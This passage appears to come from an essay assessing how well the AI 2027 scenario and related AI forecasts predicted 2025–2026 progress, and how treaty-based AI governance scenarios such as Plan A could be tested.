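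Kokotajlo did well at predicting the next kind of AI system but worse at predicting how companies and governments would respond. *How did Leo do?* (2026) used an AI model to check the main claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). A reply to it similarly called the essay's central thesis about a race with China a weak point. These are informal judgments about a handful of cases, but if the pattern is real, it is a problem for treaty scenarios, which depend mostly on governments.

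Selection is also a problem, because many people made guesses about AI in 2021 and readers went back to this essay partly because it had turned out well. Asked how much the record should count, Kokotajlo told Collier, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* forecast fewer years ahead but had to cover more changes in the technology.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year of progress in the story took roughly 18 months in reality.

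That figure depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories, which made their own score worse. They think compute is a weaker indicator of AI's progress than capability, which is a reasonable basis for the choice.

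The table shows some of the items, including two that they judged in words and one that they graded later.

| Item | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First developer valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
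| Reliability of AI agents | Impressive but unreliable | Broadly as described, perhaps slightly better for coding |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

*AI 2027* started from a coding score of 72 per cent, and the actual gain was about a fifth of what it predicted. Ordinary forecasters also aimed too high. In a survey about 2025, they expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the result was 81. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close on the leading company's revenue. On this evidence, the story form did not ruin the scenario's forecasts or make them much more accurate.

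The size of the leader's margin matters more for policy than the coding score, because under Plan C the leading American developer uses its lead to work on safety. A company whose rivals are at most two months behind has very little time for that. An average that counts benchmarks, revenue and compute does not measure this margin.

A single measure of pace also works only for events that happen late. If China never brings its AI projects together, that part of the scenario won't come true at any pace. Kokotajlo allows for this by first judging whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction. But that judgment is his own, and a friendly grader can describe most failures as delays. Other claims are hard to grade at all. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes seriously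 wrong.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review written six months after the scenario was published, found that an AI agent beat the computer-use test score projected for August, but not until October. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland treats such errors as a drawback that comes with offering specific hypotheses.

### Behind schedule, then ahead of it

The group raised its figure to about 75 per cent in a preliminary note in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of this change may come from the scoring, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the coding test was one of the scenario's clearest misses. According to the update, the largest error was now in public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI. The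 chosen survey showed no increase, though the group thinks AI has plainly become more prominent and wonders whether it picked the wrong measure.

The lowest-scoring February category was "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI. *AI 2027* started with too high an estimate of uplift, and was published before METR released a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project says its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. In a comment on an assessment by the newsletter Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author wrote that the low score was mostly due to this correction and less to the rate of change.

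By November, progress on a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take from METR's report. They calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of its happening by then had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

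METR's estimate covers one company and relies partly on that company's own index. Anthropic also removed a good deal from the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. An acceleration also need not continue. The November update reports that all its authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers during 2027, while Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent.

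*AI 2027* would have seemed too fast to a reader in February and too slow to one who relied mainly on METR's report in November. It may still compare well with the alternatives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored how well several groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. People who took AI scenarios seriously in 2025 were therefore better prepared for 2026 than those who dismissed them.

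### Why a good forecast does not test a treaty

If every prediction about AI's abilities in Plan A came true by 2029, that would show that its authors understand the technology. It would be much weaker evidence about whether China would sign the deal or whether the next American president would keep it.

Most of Plan A's important predictions are about what would happen if governments acted as it proposes. If governments refuse, nobody will find out whether those predictions were right. Even if they agree and 2040 goes well, it might also have gone well without the deal, and nobody will be able to check. Some parts of the plan can still be tested.

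| Claim | Can anyone test it without the deal? |
|---|---|
| Without a slowdown, AI will automate AI research by about 2030 | Yes, by waiting, unless somebody slows it down |
| Monitored data centres can be working within 6 to 18 months | Yes, by building one |
| Inspectors can account for about 99 per cent of compute | Partly. A government could hide some of its own chips and pay a team to find them |
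| China will accept the deal and keep it | No, though talks on smaller matters give hints |
| Ten years is long enough to solve alignment | No, though progress before a deal shows how hard the problem is |

The easiest claims to test are mostly about engineering. If monitoring equipment passes a trial, readers should be more confident in the equipment but only slightly more confident in the Chinese government.

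Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. If a president reads *AI 2027* and restrains the developers, the race it describes won't take place and its dates will look wrong. A company could instead read about a Chinese rival two months behind and decide to hurry. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so if the predicted systems arrive late, the group could blame the pauses. Publishing in advance how many weeks of delay it expects from a given pause would make its forecasts easier to check.

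### Influence in Washington

The group has reached people in power. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, less than three months after Plan A came out. This shows that officials were willing to listen, but not that a scenario changed anyone's decision or that a government is close to adopting the plan.

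It is also easy to see influence where there may be none. On 5 August the group published proposals titled "How to pace the US frontier". Five weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He may have taken the phrase from the group, or both may have picked it up from the people around them. Better evidence of influence would be a draft bill that changed after its writers read the scenario, or an official who described the change under oath.

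Proof that a scenario influenced decisions would not show that its plan was right. Shell's planners were right about the oil supply but persuaded only a minority, and a vivid scenario could persuade most of its readers of a bad plan. The number of readers measures how well people liked the story, and perhaps how worried they already were.

### What a real test would need

The easiest improvement is for a team to keep two dated copies of its assumptions and their probabilities, one from before it writes the scenario and one from after. Readers could then see whether writing the scenario had moved the estimates closer to what happened or further from it. Lifland's odds for Plan A are a start, but they concern outcomes that are decades away or may never be tested. A more useful prediction would be that, if America limits research computing at home by the end of 2027, there is a 30 per cent chance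 that China opens talks on inspections within a year. One such prediction proves almost nothing, but a few dozen would show whether events the team gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

Critics should make dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) does this for capabilities. Its author thinks *AI 2027* is very wrong and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. A specialist who doubts that Beijing would ever admit inspectors could also register a dated forecast.

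Small policies allow a rough comparison of what happens with and without them. If some American states require AI audits by law and others do not, researchers can check a scenario's predictions against the results in both groups. The states will differ in other ways, and their results can't show what a treaty with China would do, but the comparison would show whether scenario writers can predict the effects of any policy at all.

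An experiment could test the method without waiting to see how real events turn out. Researchers would write a draft treaty with known faults, such as a deadline that comes before the inspection equipment could exist. They would randomly assign teams either to play the treaty out as a scenario or to spend the same number of hours on an ordinary written review, then count the faults each team found. Both groups need equal time because any plan improves when people spend longer on it.

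The number of teams a study needs depends on how much the method helps. If ordinary reviewers find a particular fault 40 per cent of the time and scenario writers find it 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 100 teams of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If the figures were 30 and 80 per cent, about 15 of each would be enough.
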